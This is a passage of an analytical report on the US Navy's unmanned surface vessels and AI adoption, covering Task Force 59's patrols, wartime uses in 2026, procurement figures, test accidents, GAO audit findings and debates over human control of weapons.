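A 30-fold increase is more plausible for one small partner. A country with a single coastal radar that suddenly receives everybody else's pictures could well see 30 times as much as before, although the boats and radars together cover no more than they did. Chernitzer also explained the increase using a single imagined country, one that sees 30 kilometres off its coast. He said that one unmanned craft with radar would double that distance and a second would triple it. This is true along one line out to sea, but the country would not necessarily see everything on either side of that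 line.

The fleet should watch straits and smuggling routes rather than try to cover the whole area. The Bab al-Mandeb is less than 20 miles wide at its narrowest, so one boat in the middle could see from shore to shore, and a few more would allow for breakdowns. Any vessel that enters the Red Sea from the south has to pass them. The same boats scattered over the Arabian Sea would mostly film empty water. Smugglers who land on Yemen's southern coast don't go through the strait, so the fleet also needs craft along their routes and has to move them when the smugglers change routes.

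Between February and April 2025, an Australian-led task force used four of Task Force 59's USVs to patrol the Red Sea for more than 50 days. Combined Maritime Forces (2025), the 46-nation partnership that ran the patrol, described a "constant, all-weather watch" over an operating area of 219,000 square kilometres, about half of the sea. If each boat could see 10 miles, the four together would have seen only 1.5 per cent of that area at a time. The patrol was useful, but it relied more on remote control and good cameras than on autonomy. People steered the boats throughout, with help from civilian and Navy specialists, after nearly a year of preparation.

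### The missing error rates

No detection or false-alarm rate for Task Force 59's software appears to be public. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because an alert system's usefulness depends on what share of its alerts justify sending a ship.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 vessels cross a patrolled area in a day and two of them are smuggling weapons. Software that catches 90 per cent of smugglers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else will produce about 52 alerts. Fewer than two of these are real, and an analyst has to rule out the other 50 without dismissing a smuggler. If the false-alarm rate falls to half a per cent, a difference that would not show in a press release, there are about seven alerts, and a small team could check each of them properly.

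In September 2023 the Navy's 4th Fleet, which covers Central and South America, tested how well a Saildrone's radar and electronic sensors detected surface targets near Key West. According to U.S. 4th Fleet's *C4F's Hybrid Fleet Completes Target Detection Test* (2023), the test was meant to show how many Saildrones a given area needs and how to get the best chance of detecting suspected drug runners. The fleet called it a success and "one small step". A figure from that test would still give little evidence of how well software can pick out odd behaviour among the fishing boats and tankers of the Gulf.

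### From trials to patrols, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, after the trials, seven of the fleet's task forces used 12 types of unmanned craft with crewed ships to track Iranian vessels around the Strait of Hormuz. That autumn an unmanned speedboat launched small Switchblade missiles and destroyed a target boat after a sailor in Bahrain gave the order to fire. In January 2024 the fleet set up Task Group 59.1, with seven sailors and some civilian contractors, to move the boats from testing into operations, according to Stars and Stripes (2024).

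Chernitzer said that Task Force 59 was not involved in defending merchant ships in the Red Sea, which Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking at the time. The Navy's list of "firsts" also needs care. NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Holds Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) credits an officer who took over in July 2024 with the first remote launch of a loitering munition from an unmanned system, but the speedboat had launched the Switchblade, also a loitering munition, the year before.

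The task group's commander, Lieutenant Luis Echeverria, told the Surface Navy Association in early 2025 that the group's first job, sending a small boat called Lightfish into the Red Sea with untested deception equipment, had failed. After changes to the boat and the procedures, it sailed for 17 days and covered 600 nautical miles, as Navy Times (2025) reported. Its average speed was about one and a half knots, slower than walking pace, so a boat like this can observe passing smugglers but is too slow to follow them. In the spring of 2025 the group tested small vessels that could find their position when the GPS signal was jammed or faked.

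Theft has been a persistent problem. In August 2022 an Iranian ship took a Saildrone in tow and released it about four hours later, after the fleet had to send a patrol ship and a helicopter, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf*. Two days later another Iranian ship lifted two Saildrones out of the Red Sea and kept them overnight. The two Saildrones had operated there for more than 200 days without incident, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea*. Echeverria said that attempts increased after October 2023 but that the Navy had kept all its craft. Each rescue by a warship uses some of the crewed ship time that the boats are supposed to save, and an enemy can reach the boats most easily in the straits where they are most useful.

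### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran at the end of February 2026. A month later, CENTCOM confirmed that its Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, the 16-foot speedboats, were on patrol. They had logged over 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles, according to *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026). The war had lasted more than 600 hours by then, so on average less than one boat was at sea at a time. A source also told Jeans that one of the craft had broken down in a recent failed test in the region. CENTCOM declined to discuss it.

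The next two uses were more striking, and both involved the Corsair, a 24-foot boat from Saronic that Task Force 59 had begun to field in late March. On 8 June an American Apache helicopter came down off Oman. A Corsair found the two crew members in the water, they climbed aboard, and it carried them to where a helicopter could hoist them up. The rescue took about two hours, according to ABC7's *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026). This is the best single piece of evidence for the boats so far, because it shows them doing something valuable in a war without putting another crew at risk.

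On 12 July three Corsairs packed with explosives hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base. CENTCOM called it the first American use of sea drones in combat, which is true only if the March patrols do not count as combat use. Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* (2026) describes CENTCOM's 24-second video, which shows the boats approaching docks and three explosions but is not a damage assessment. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the boats were launched by Task Force Scorpion Strike, an attack drone squadron that special operations forces had created, rather than by Task Force 59.

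The rescue and the strike provide little evidence about AI for maritime awareness, because the searchers knew roughly where to look and the strike's target was a dock. AGSI's *Emerging Technologies and U.S. Military Power in the Gulf* reports that CENTCOM used AI heavily in the war to merge intelligence and speed up targeting, but that is a different task from spotting an unusual fishing boat. An unnamed American official told Oliverio that the unmanned systems had been effective, particularly in reducing risk to personnel. Cooper, who built up Task Force 59, now heads CENTCOM, so most of the favourable statements come from a command whose leader has a stake in the idea.

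The war has also exposed a weakness on land. On 28 February, Iranian missiles and drones hit the Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain and destroyed two satellite communications terminals. Boats that depend on people in a control room need at least one backup control room.

Task Force 59 still exists, but it is now one of several units in a much larger effort, and much of the purpose has moved from watching to attacking. In August CENTCOM announced Task Force Falcon Strike, which will operate attack drones in the air, on the surface and under water with partner countries, according to Seapower's *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026). In November the Pentagon said it had delivered over 100 surface and underwater craft to CENTCOM during the year, according to Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The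 statement does not give separate figures for the two kinds or the number that are working. The total is roughly what Cooper had wanted by 2023, and this time the Pentagon did not have to wait for partners to buy the craft.

### Seizures

There is no publicly confirmed case of Task Force 59's boats leading to an arrest or seizure, which would be the plainest test of the original idea. In January 2024, after two Navy SEALs died in an Arabian Sea boarding that seized Iranian-made missile parts, a reporter asked Cooper whether drones had taken part. He replied that they were "specifically designed to conduct interdiction operations", without confirming or denying their involvement, and the fleet declined to comment. The announcement of the 2025 Red Sea patrol mentioned lessons and observations but no seizure.

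The one well-documented success happened in the Caribbean, far from Task Force 59's region. On 16 October 2025, an unmanned vessel detected and tracked a suspect boat there until a Navy ship could stop it, according to Williams (2026) in *Navy's unmanned vessels key to $81 million cocaine seizure in Caribbean*. Task Force 59 set out to produce this same sequence of events. But a separate drug-enforcement task force had already designated the target, so the case is better evidence for tracking than for software that picks a smuggler out of ordinary traffic. The publicity came more than seven months later, and UK Defence Journal noted that Saildrone, which made the vessel, promoted the seizure alongside a new contract. One seizure since the boats arrived there in 2023 is enough to show that the method can work, but not to estimate how often it does.

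### The Pacific

The Navy wants these boats mainly for a possible war with China, but the Gulf is a poor stand-in for the Pacific. Rear Admiral Douglas Sasse, who directs the CNO's assessment division, said at the Sea-Air-Space conference in April 2026 that a "really great capability" in the Middle East or Europe "may not translate over to the Pacific, where the distances are way, way greater", according to Breaking Defense's *Not one-drone-fits-all*.

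The figures support him. Saronic gives the Corsair a range of 1,000 nautical miles, which is plenty in the Gulf. Guam, a major American base in the western Pacific, is about 1,500 from Taiwan, so a Corsair could not make even a one-way trip from there without refuelling or being carried part of the way. The American bases on Okinawa are much nearer. Larger vessels can go further, but they cost more and commanders will be less willing to lose them. The software may also work less well in the Pacific. Sonar behaves differently in warm, salty shallows than in cold, deep water, and a program trained on the habits of Gulf fishing boats has no data on those in the South China Sea. Lessons about how to keep the boats supplied, how many people they need and what breaks should carry over.

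The secrecy that Admiral Paparo defended at WEST in 2024 leaves outsiders little chance to check whether the Navy has made the adjustment. "There's a good reason why you haven't heard about what we're doing", he said. Scott reports in *Pacific Fleet commander wants wraps kept on unmanned capability development* that he did not want to hand China the Navy's playbook. Paparo described Task Force 59 and the 4th Fleet's work as "battle labs" that contribute to the same concept of unmanned operations.

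Keeping these details secret makes tactical sense. If China knew how the boats communicate or how they would approach a fleet, it could prepare a defence, and it could use a published detection rate to work out how many decoys to build. But at WEST in June 2021, Paparo had spoken openly about an unmanned exercise off San Diego and argued that deterrence depends on capability, intent and the adversary's awareness of both. A capability that could win a battle therefore has no deterrent effect if the adversary doesn't know about it.

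Secrecy also distorts what the public learns. The Navy announces exercises, partners and successes, while most failures come out through an unusually frank lieutenant or an anonymous source. Someone who reads only the announcements will think the boats are more reliable than they are, and won't know whether undisclosed work succeeded or failed. The Navy could release some figures at little risk to security, such as how often boats break down, how many people it takes to run each one and how often an operator has to take over. These figures would do more to justify a larger purchase than another announcement of total hours at sea.

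## Budgets, tests and outside reviews: how fast the Navy should adopt these systems

Speakers at WEST disagree about how many unmanned craft the Navy should buy before it has the sailors, spare parts and commanders to use them, though few doubt that it should have more.

### The case for speed

Navy Secretary John Phelan argued for speed in his keynote on 12 February 2026. He said Ukraine had fought Russia's fleet successfully "without a traditional navy" because it moved, adapted and innovated faster. He also said drones and other weapons go out of date before the Navy can buy them. *West 2026* (Fabey, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The obsolescence is nearly immediate".

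Brent Sadler, who studies maritime security at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says in Defense One's *Crowded field of robot-boat makers vies for Navy's attention* (2026) that only unmanned vessels can be in the water soon enough to upset China's calculations. He means ships with enough range for the Pacific and room for missiles, and he expressly excludes small boats. His argument starts from China's lead in shipbuilding. AFCEA's *A Complex View of Future Naval Warfare* (2026) puts the gap at 130 warships by 2030.

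Ukraine's success is much better evidence for Phelan's argument than for Sadler's. The Ukrainian boats are mostly remote-controlled speedboats that cost about $250,000 each, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). They also fight close to home. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the Navy's director of surface warfare, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2026 that Ukraine had a "localized problem" and could concentrate on it (*To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). Ukraine's success shows that cheap boats can drive a fleet out of nearby waters, but it is little evidence of whether a $40 million ship can cross the Pacific and survive there.

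Phelan's point about obsolescence is also a reason not to buy in bulk. If a design loses its value within months, hundreds of boats ordered at once will soon be outdated. Small, frequent orders and equipment that crews can swap would suit his argument better.

### Caudle's case for order

Admiral Caudle wants the craft too, but he worries about what happens after the Navy buys them. In January 2026, a month before WEST, he told reporters that the Pentagon "can get fairly enamored" with buying things, and that each purchase has to fit how the Navy trains, maintains and deploys its forces. Otherwise, Defense One wrote, the vessels could pile up in storage.

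At WEST on 10 February, Caudle said the hard part was combining unmanned craft into packages that a regional commander could ask for, and that getting the craft was "not a challenge". The Navy puts unmanned boats with the surface force, underwater vehicles with the submarine force and drones with the aviators, an arrangement that grew out of maintenance needs. Few missions need only one kind. A commander clearing a strait might want underwater vehicles to find the mines, a boat to relay their data and a drone to keep watch, and would have to get them from three organisations. Caudle called this his "unmanned dilemma", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy exploring options to solve its 'unmanned dilemma'* (2026).

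Caudle's possible solution was a commander for robotic and autonomous systems (RAS). The admiral in charge of a carrier strike group already has subordinate commanders for strikes, air and missile defence, combat at sea and information warfare. Breaking Defense's *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push* (2026) reported that Caudle could "easily see" a RAS commander joining them. He admitted that the idea was about two weeks old. It also fits his tailored forces imperfectly, because forces sent out without a strike group would have no such staff for a RAS commander to join. Caudle added that he wasn't ready to publish a strategy for unmanned systems until he understood the command structure.

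Two new organisations followed in September 2026. On the 24th the Navy opened a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center at Little Creek, Virginia, under Rear Admiral Melvin Smith. Its three jobs are to develop ways of fighting, train sailors and test new equipment (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). The tests are to include realistic threats and jammed communications. Caudle wrote that systems that fail will be "improved, redirected, or stopped".

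Six days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole military, under a four-star officer and with powers resembling those of a separate service. He gave a reason close to Phelan's, that war was changing faster than "the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Neither this command nor the Navy centre is the commander at sea whom Caudle described. The command is supposed to get more systems into use, while the centre is supposed to stop systems that don't work, so the two could easily conflict if the command expands a system that the centre wants to stop.

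### What the Navy has bought

The Navy has shown that it can buy small boats quickly. Rear Admiral Christopher Alexander told the Surface Navy Association symposium in January 2026 that the Navy had four small USVs at the start of 2025 and close to 400 at the end, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*. In 2024, AFCEA's *The Navy Adopts Drones, Slowly* said that few new unmanned platforms would enter the inventory that fiscal year. Rebecca Gassler, who took charge of the Navy's purchases of robotic systems in December 2025, told the senators that some boats had arrived within a week during the Iran war.

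Use appears to have grown much more slowly, since the Navy's reconnaissance boats logged few hours in the first month of that war. Those hours don't describe the whole inventory, because other boats were elsewhere, but they are the sort of result Caudle warned about.

The history of the medium vessels weakens Caudle's case for a careful sequence, which might have become an excuse for waiting without outside pressure. Senator Rick Scott, who chaired the hearing, said the Navy had planned in 2025 to cut its small-boat effort to zero and to keep studying medium vessels until 2029. Congress instead put $3.6 billion for USVs into that year's budget law, including $2.1 billion for medium ones. Gassler then cancelled the Modular Attack Surface Craft, a programme that would have spent another 12 to 18 months on prototypes, and invited companies to offer vessels they had already developed. She expected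 this to save at least a year.

Officials have given several different numbers for the medium fleet.

| Date | Source | Medium USVs |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Alexander, in DefenseScoop | About 11, apparently in 2027 |
| April 2026 | Gassler, to the Senate Armed Services Committee | About 30 in the first purchase, about 70 in the longer plan |
| By May 2026 | Navy shipbuilding plan, in Galdorisi | 39 in fiscal 2027, 83 in fiscal 2031 |
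| September 2026 | Navy announcement, in Naval Today | 30 ordered, the first due by the end of fiscal 2027 |

The figure of 39 looks too high if it means vessels in service by the end of fiscal 2027, on 30 September 2027. The Navy has promised only the first of its 30 new ships by then, and even if all 30 arrived, it would need nine others. Defense One reports a longer-term target of 134 unmanned ships and 381 crewed ones. Galdorisi takes the same crewed total from the Congressional Research Service but gives no unmanned number for that plan.

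The ships will also cost much more than their purchase price. Gassler said the Navy planned to spend about $6.2 billion on roughly 70 vessels, or $89 million each, compared with an average purchase price of $40 million. Trinque explained that the larger figure includes operating costs. The Navy assumes each ship will last only five years, so maintaining a fleet of 83 would take about 17 replacements a year, or some $660 million annually at today's price. Scott put the fiscal 2027 budget for medium USVs at $171 million. Gassler replied that the money from 2025 would cover 2027 and that funding would rise again in 2028, but the increase depends on Congress.

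### The 2025 boat tests

Some of the software meant to control the small boats was failing as the boats arrived. In July 2025 the Navy held a test off California to demonstrate the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. One stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats.

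A few weeks earlier, in a separate test, a support boat was towing a BlackSea craft when the craft suddenly accelerated. It capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. After the accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The account relies largely on anonymous sources, although Reuters obtained and checked videos of the collision.

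Two accidents are too few to establish a failure rate, and one purpose of testing is to find faults before a war. Saronic's Corsair rescued two airmen off Oman less than a year later. But the reported cause matters because the Navy wants to combine boats, software and equipment from many suppliers, and every combination creates another chance of communication errors between the parts. Gassler's statement to the Senate, nine months after the collision, that "the constraint is no longer engineering" was too confident.

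Seven companies completed sea trials in the competition for the medium vessels, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*. The Navy checked, among other things, whether each vessel could perceive its surroundings, obey the collision rules and complete a long mission. Those are sensible minimum requirements, but none of them tests how a vessel performs against an enemy. Less than six months passed between the deadline for proposals and the production awards.

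Sebastien Grall of Exail, a French company that makes autonomous vessels, complained at WEST 2026 that the American exercises his firm had joined "are not testing reliability". He said a few hours in calm water are easier to prepare for than 30 days on the open ocean without human help. Grall has a commercial interest in tests that favour durable vessels, but he is right about the difference. A vessel that needs a repair crew every week would have to stay near a port or a crewed ship.

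Other executives on the same panel wanted the Navy to relax its requirements. Ryan Scholl, a retired admiral at the boat maker Kraken, called for an "80% solution now". Greg Ostrin of L3Harris, who runs its networking business rather than its autonomy software, said that companies spend much of their time and money on the last 5 or 10 per cent of requirements. Both firms would be paid sooner under such a policy. It makes sense for a camera with a slightly shorter range than the Navy wanted, but not for throttle control, and Ostrin did exclude anything unsafe or useless in combat. The Navy would still find it difficult to know beforehand which unmet requirements are harmless.

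### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the Navy's efforts between January 2023 and March 2025 and interviewed over 200 officials. It issued a classified report, then a public summary, *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, in June 2026.

GAO found that senior officers had known for more than a decade that reforms were necessary, but frequent changes of leadership had stalled them. The Navy still organised its requirements, budgets and purchases separately for ships, submarines and aircraft, so unmanned craft had to compete with destroyers for money. It had also fixed the requirements for its largest unmanned vessels early, which in GAO's experience leads to long delays and equipment that is less relevant by the time it arrives. Leading companies instead build a version, let users try it and revise the requirements.

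GAO's criticism of fixed requirements supports Phelan, and its criticism of separate organisations supports Caudle, who described much the same dilemma. The findings also suggest that speed and order conflict less than the speeches imply, since poor organisation was a cause of delay. GAO does not judge the purchase of the 400 small boats because its fieldwork ended before most of them arrived.

The Navy agreed orally with GAO's three recommendations and brought its scattered programmes together under Gassler. Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve Drone Development Via Reorganization, Iterative Approach* reported that, according to GAO, the Navy had still not fully carried out the recommendations. Turnover has also continued. The Navy dismissed the admiral in charge of unmanned vessels in 2025, President Trump dismissed Phelan ten weeks after his WEST speech, and Hegseth put the Pentagon's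 unmanned systems under another new office in mid-2026.

### Hulls without a plan

George Galdorisi, a retired naval officer who writes often about unmanned vessels, criticized the Navy in May 2026 for announcing large purchases without a concept of operations, which he wrote "in even the most basic form, has not yet emerged". In January, officials had said they would finish such documents for small and medium USVs within several months. Galdorisi says Congress has been reluctant to pay without one. Congress was reluctant for years, but it had already provided the $2.1 billion when he wrote. MARTAC is the only company whose boats he names as proof that the technology is ready, so that part of his argument would benefit from a second opinion.

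The objection is sound, and the Senate hearing supports it better than Galdorisi does. The Navy plans to buy fairly simple vessels and put the sensors, weapons or supplies in standard shipping containers. Trinque said in April that the Navy had only one specific requirement for a container, from the Pacific Fleet, and was collecting others. If the Navy knew what it wanted 30 ships to do, it would have a longer list. Rylan Hamilton, whose company Blue Water Autonomy builds medium USVs, told WEST that the Navy was "a little bit behind" on payloads. Hamilton wants to sell hulls, so he had no commercial reason to point this out, except perhaps to make the hulls more useful.

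The Navy has tried interchangeable equipment before, on the littoral combat ship. Trinque said that effort combined new ships, new systems and a new way of fitting them together, and "collapsed under its own weight". This time the Navy wants suppliers to take equipment that already works, fit it into a 20- or 40-foot container and connect it to the ship's power, cooling water and data through standard links. Using proven equipment removes one of the three risks, but the ships and the method of fitting them out are still new, and there is no crew aboard to fix a bad connection.

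Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, sees a further danger in the number of companies competing to build USVs. He told Defense One that about a dozen want to be major builders, with two or three dozen smaller ones behind them, while steady Navy orders might support only two. He called this "a little bit of a bubble". The September awards went to three companies, so his estimate looks roughly right for now. Two others had sued over their exclusion from the competition, according to *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out* (Ceder, 2026).

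The Navy has encouraged the bubble. Gassler said she could tell investors about some $15 billion of planned spending "if you also invest". The Navy has benefited from finished designs that investors paid for. But if a builder later failed, the Navy would own vessels whose software and spare parts came from a company that no longer existed. It could reduce that risk by insisting on the rights to the software and technical drawings before it orders more vessels.

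### AI adoption

AI needs a separate timetable because the Navy can install software on a ship without a new hull or crew, and sailors can come to depend on it before anyone has decided they should.

According to AFCEA, the person who challenged Caudle at WEST 2026 over the lack of an AI strategy also said that junior officers led the Navy's AI task forces, and asked how he would expand the use of AI in the fleet. Caudle pointed to the older strategy and promised progress ("We're going to get there"), but he mostly listed uses for AI rather than setting out a plan. DefenseScoop's *Navy CNO is 'all ahead flank' on AI* describes his three categories: finding trends across the force, such as which sailors are most at risk of a motorcycle accident; recognising things, from objects on the seabed to targets; and taking over repetitive work, such as writing the instructions for replacing a pump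 seal. He expected AI to improve decisions at sea more than to reduce crews, and thought job cuts were more likely ashore.

Two days later Phelan told the same conference that the Navy was "rapidly adopting AI", as GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy's Future Fleet Hinges on Autonomy, Agility* reported. He also described a kit that collects data aboard ships so that the Navy can retrain its AI models during operations, according to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026). The kit could improve later AI, but it doesn't show that the fleet uses much AI now. Caudle's account is more believable because he was admitting a weakness in his own service.

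The Navy has since issued a *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI* dates it to 15 June 2026, and the Navy announced it on 14 July. The strategy contains more than a dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). It also sets out a five-stage cycle that starts with data from sensors, weapons and ships and is meant to end in an effect on the enemy. The Navy says it will pick the most promising projects, evaluate them quickly and expand those that succeed. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, called the strategy "permission to sprint" in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*.

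The questioner therefore got a strategy five months after asking. One of the strategy's measures is how quickly the Navy adapts. This is useful but incomplete, because adapting quickly can also spread a bad model through the fleet, so the Navy would need to track errors as carefully as speed.

John Babick, a retired naval officer, proposes a more practical standard. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, writes for the executive officer, a ship's second-in-command. He wants AI that:

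- works fully without an outside connection
- shows its reasoning and the data behind it
- doesn't disrupt the ship's networks
- measurably reduces the crew's workload
- fails obviously enough for sailors to notice

Babick works for EdgeRunner and has a background in AI that runs on local hardware, so the first test suits his business. It is still a good test, because an enemy will try to cut a ship's communications links and a ship can reveal its position by transmitting.

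Babick's more original warning is that sailors who depend on these systems could lose the ability to sort radar contacts or plan repairs, just as they lost much of their skill at navigating by the stars after GPS arrived. He would ask whether the crew has a manual method and practises it, and whether the knowledge is in the sailors or the software. He also notes that a maintenance model trained on data from peacetime sailing may give bad advice when a ship runs its engines hard in combat.

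These tests become harder to apply as decisions get faster. An engineer can spend ten minutes checking why a program recommends replacing a pump, but an operator with a missile seconds away has no time to check, so the checking has to happen beforehand in training and trials. Retraining a model at sea makes that checking even harder, because the model a crew uses in a fight may differ from the one the Navy tested.

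### Human control of weapons

WEST speakers have said very little on the public record about human control of weapons. The clearest remark on human control in 2026 came from Jennifer Edgin, acting deputy chief of naval operations for information warfare, who wanted a "human in the loop" to correct AI that goes off course. AFCEA's *3D Tasks Are Optimal for Artificial Intelligence Application* (2026) shows that she was talking about AI in general, and her examples were chores such as reformatting data.

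Caudle came closer to the subject when he imagined software that spots an incoming missile among thousands of contacts and recommends a laser, a gun or an interceptor. "Recommends" implies that a person decides, but he didn't say how long that person would have, or whether the system could fire if nobody answered. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already allows such defences on crewed ships. The harder case is an unmanned ship with missiles for attacking other vessels, which Sadler wants. Trinque told the Senate that crewed ships would keep command of unmanned ones "under the most challenging combat conditions", but he didn't explain how they would do so if an enemy jammed the link.
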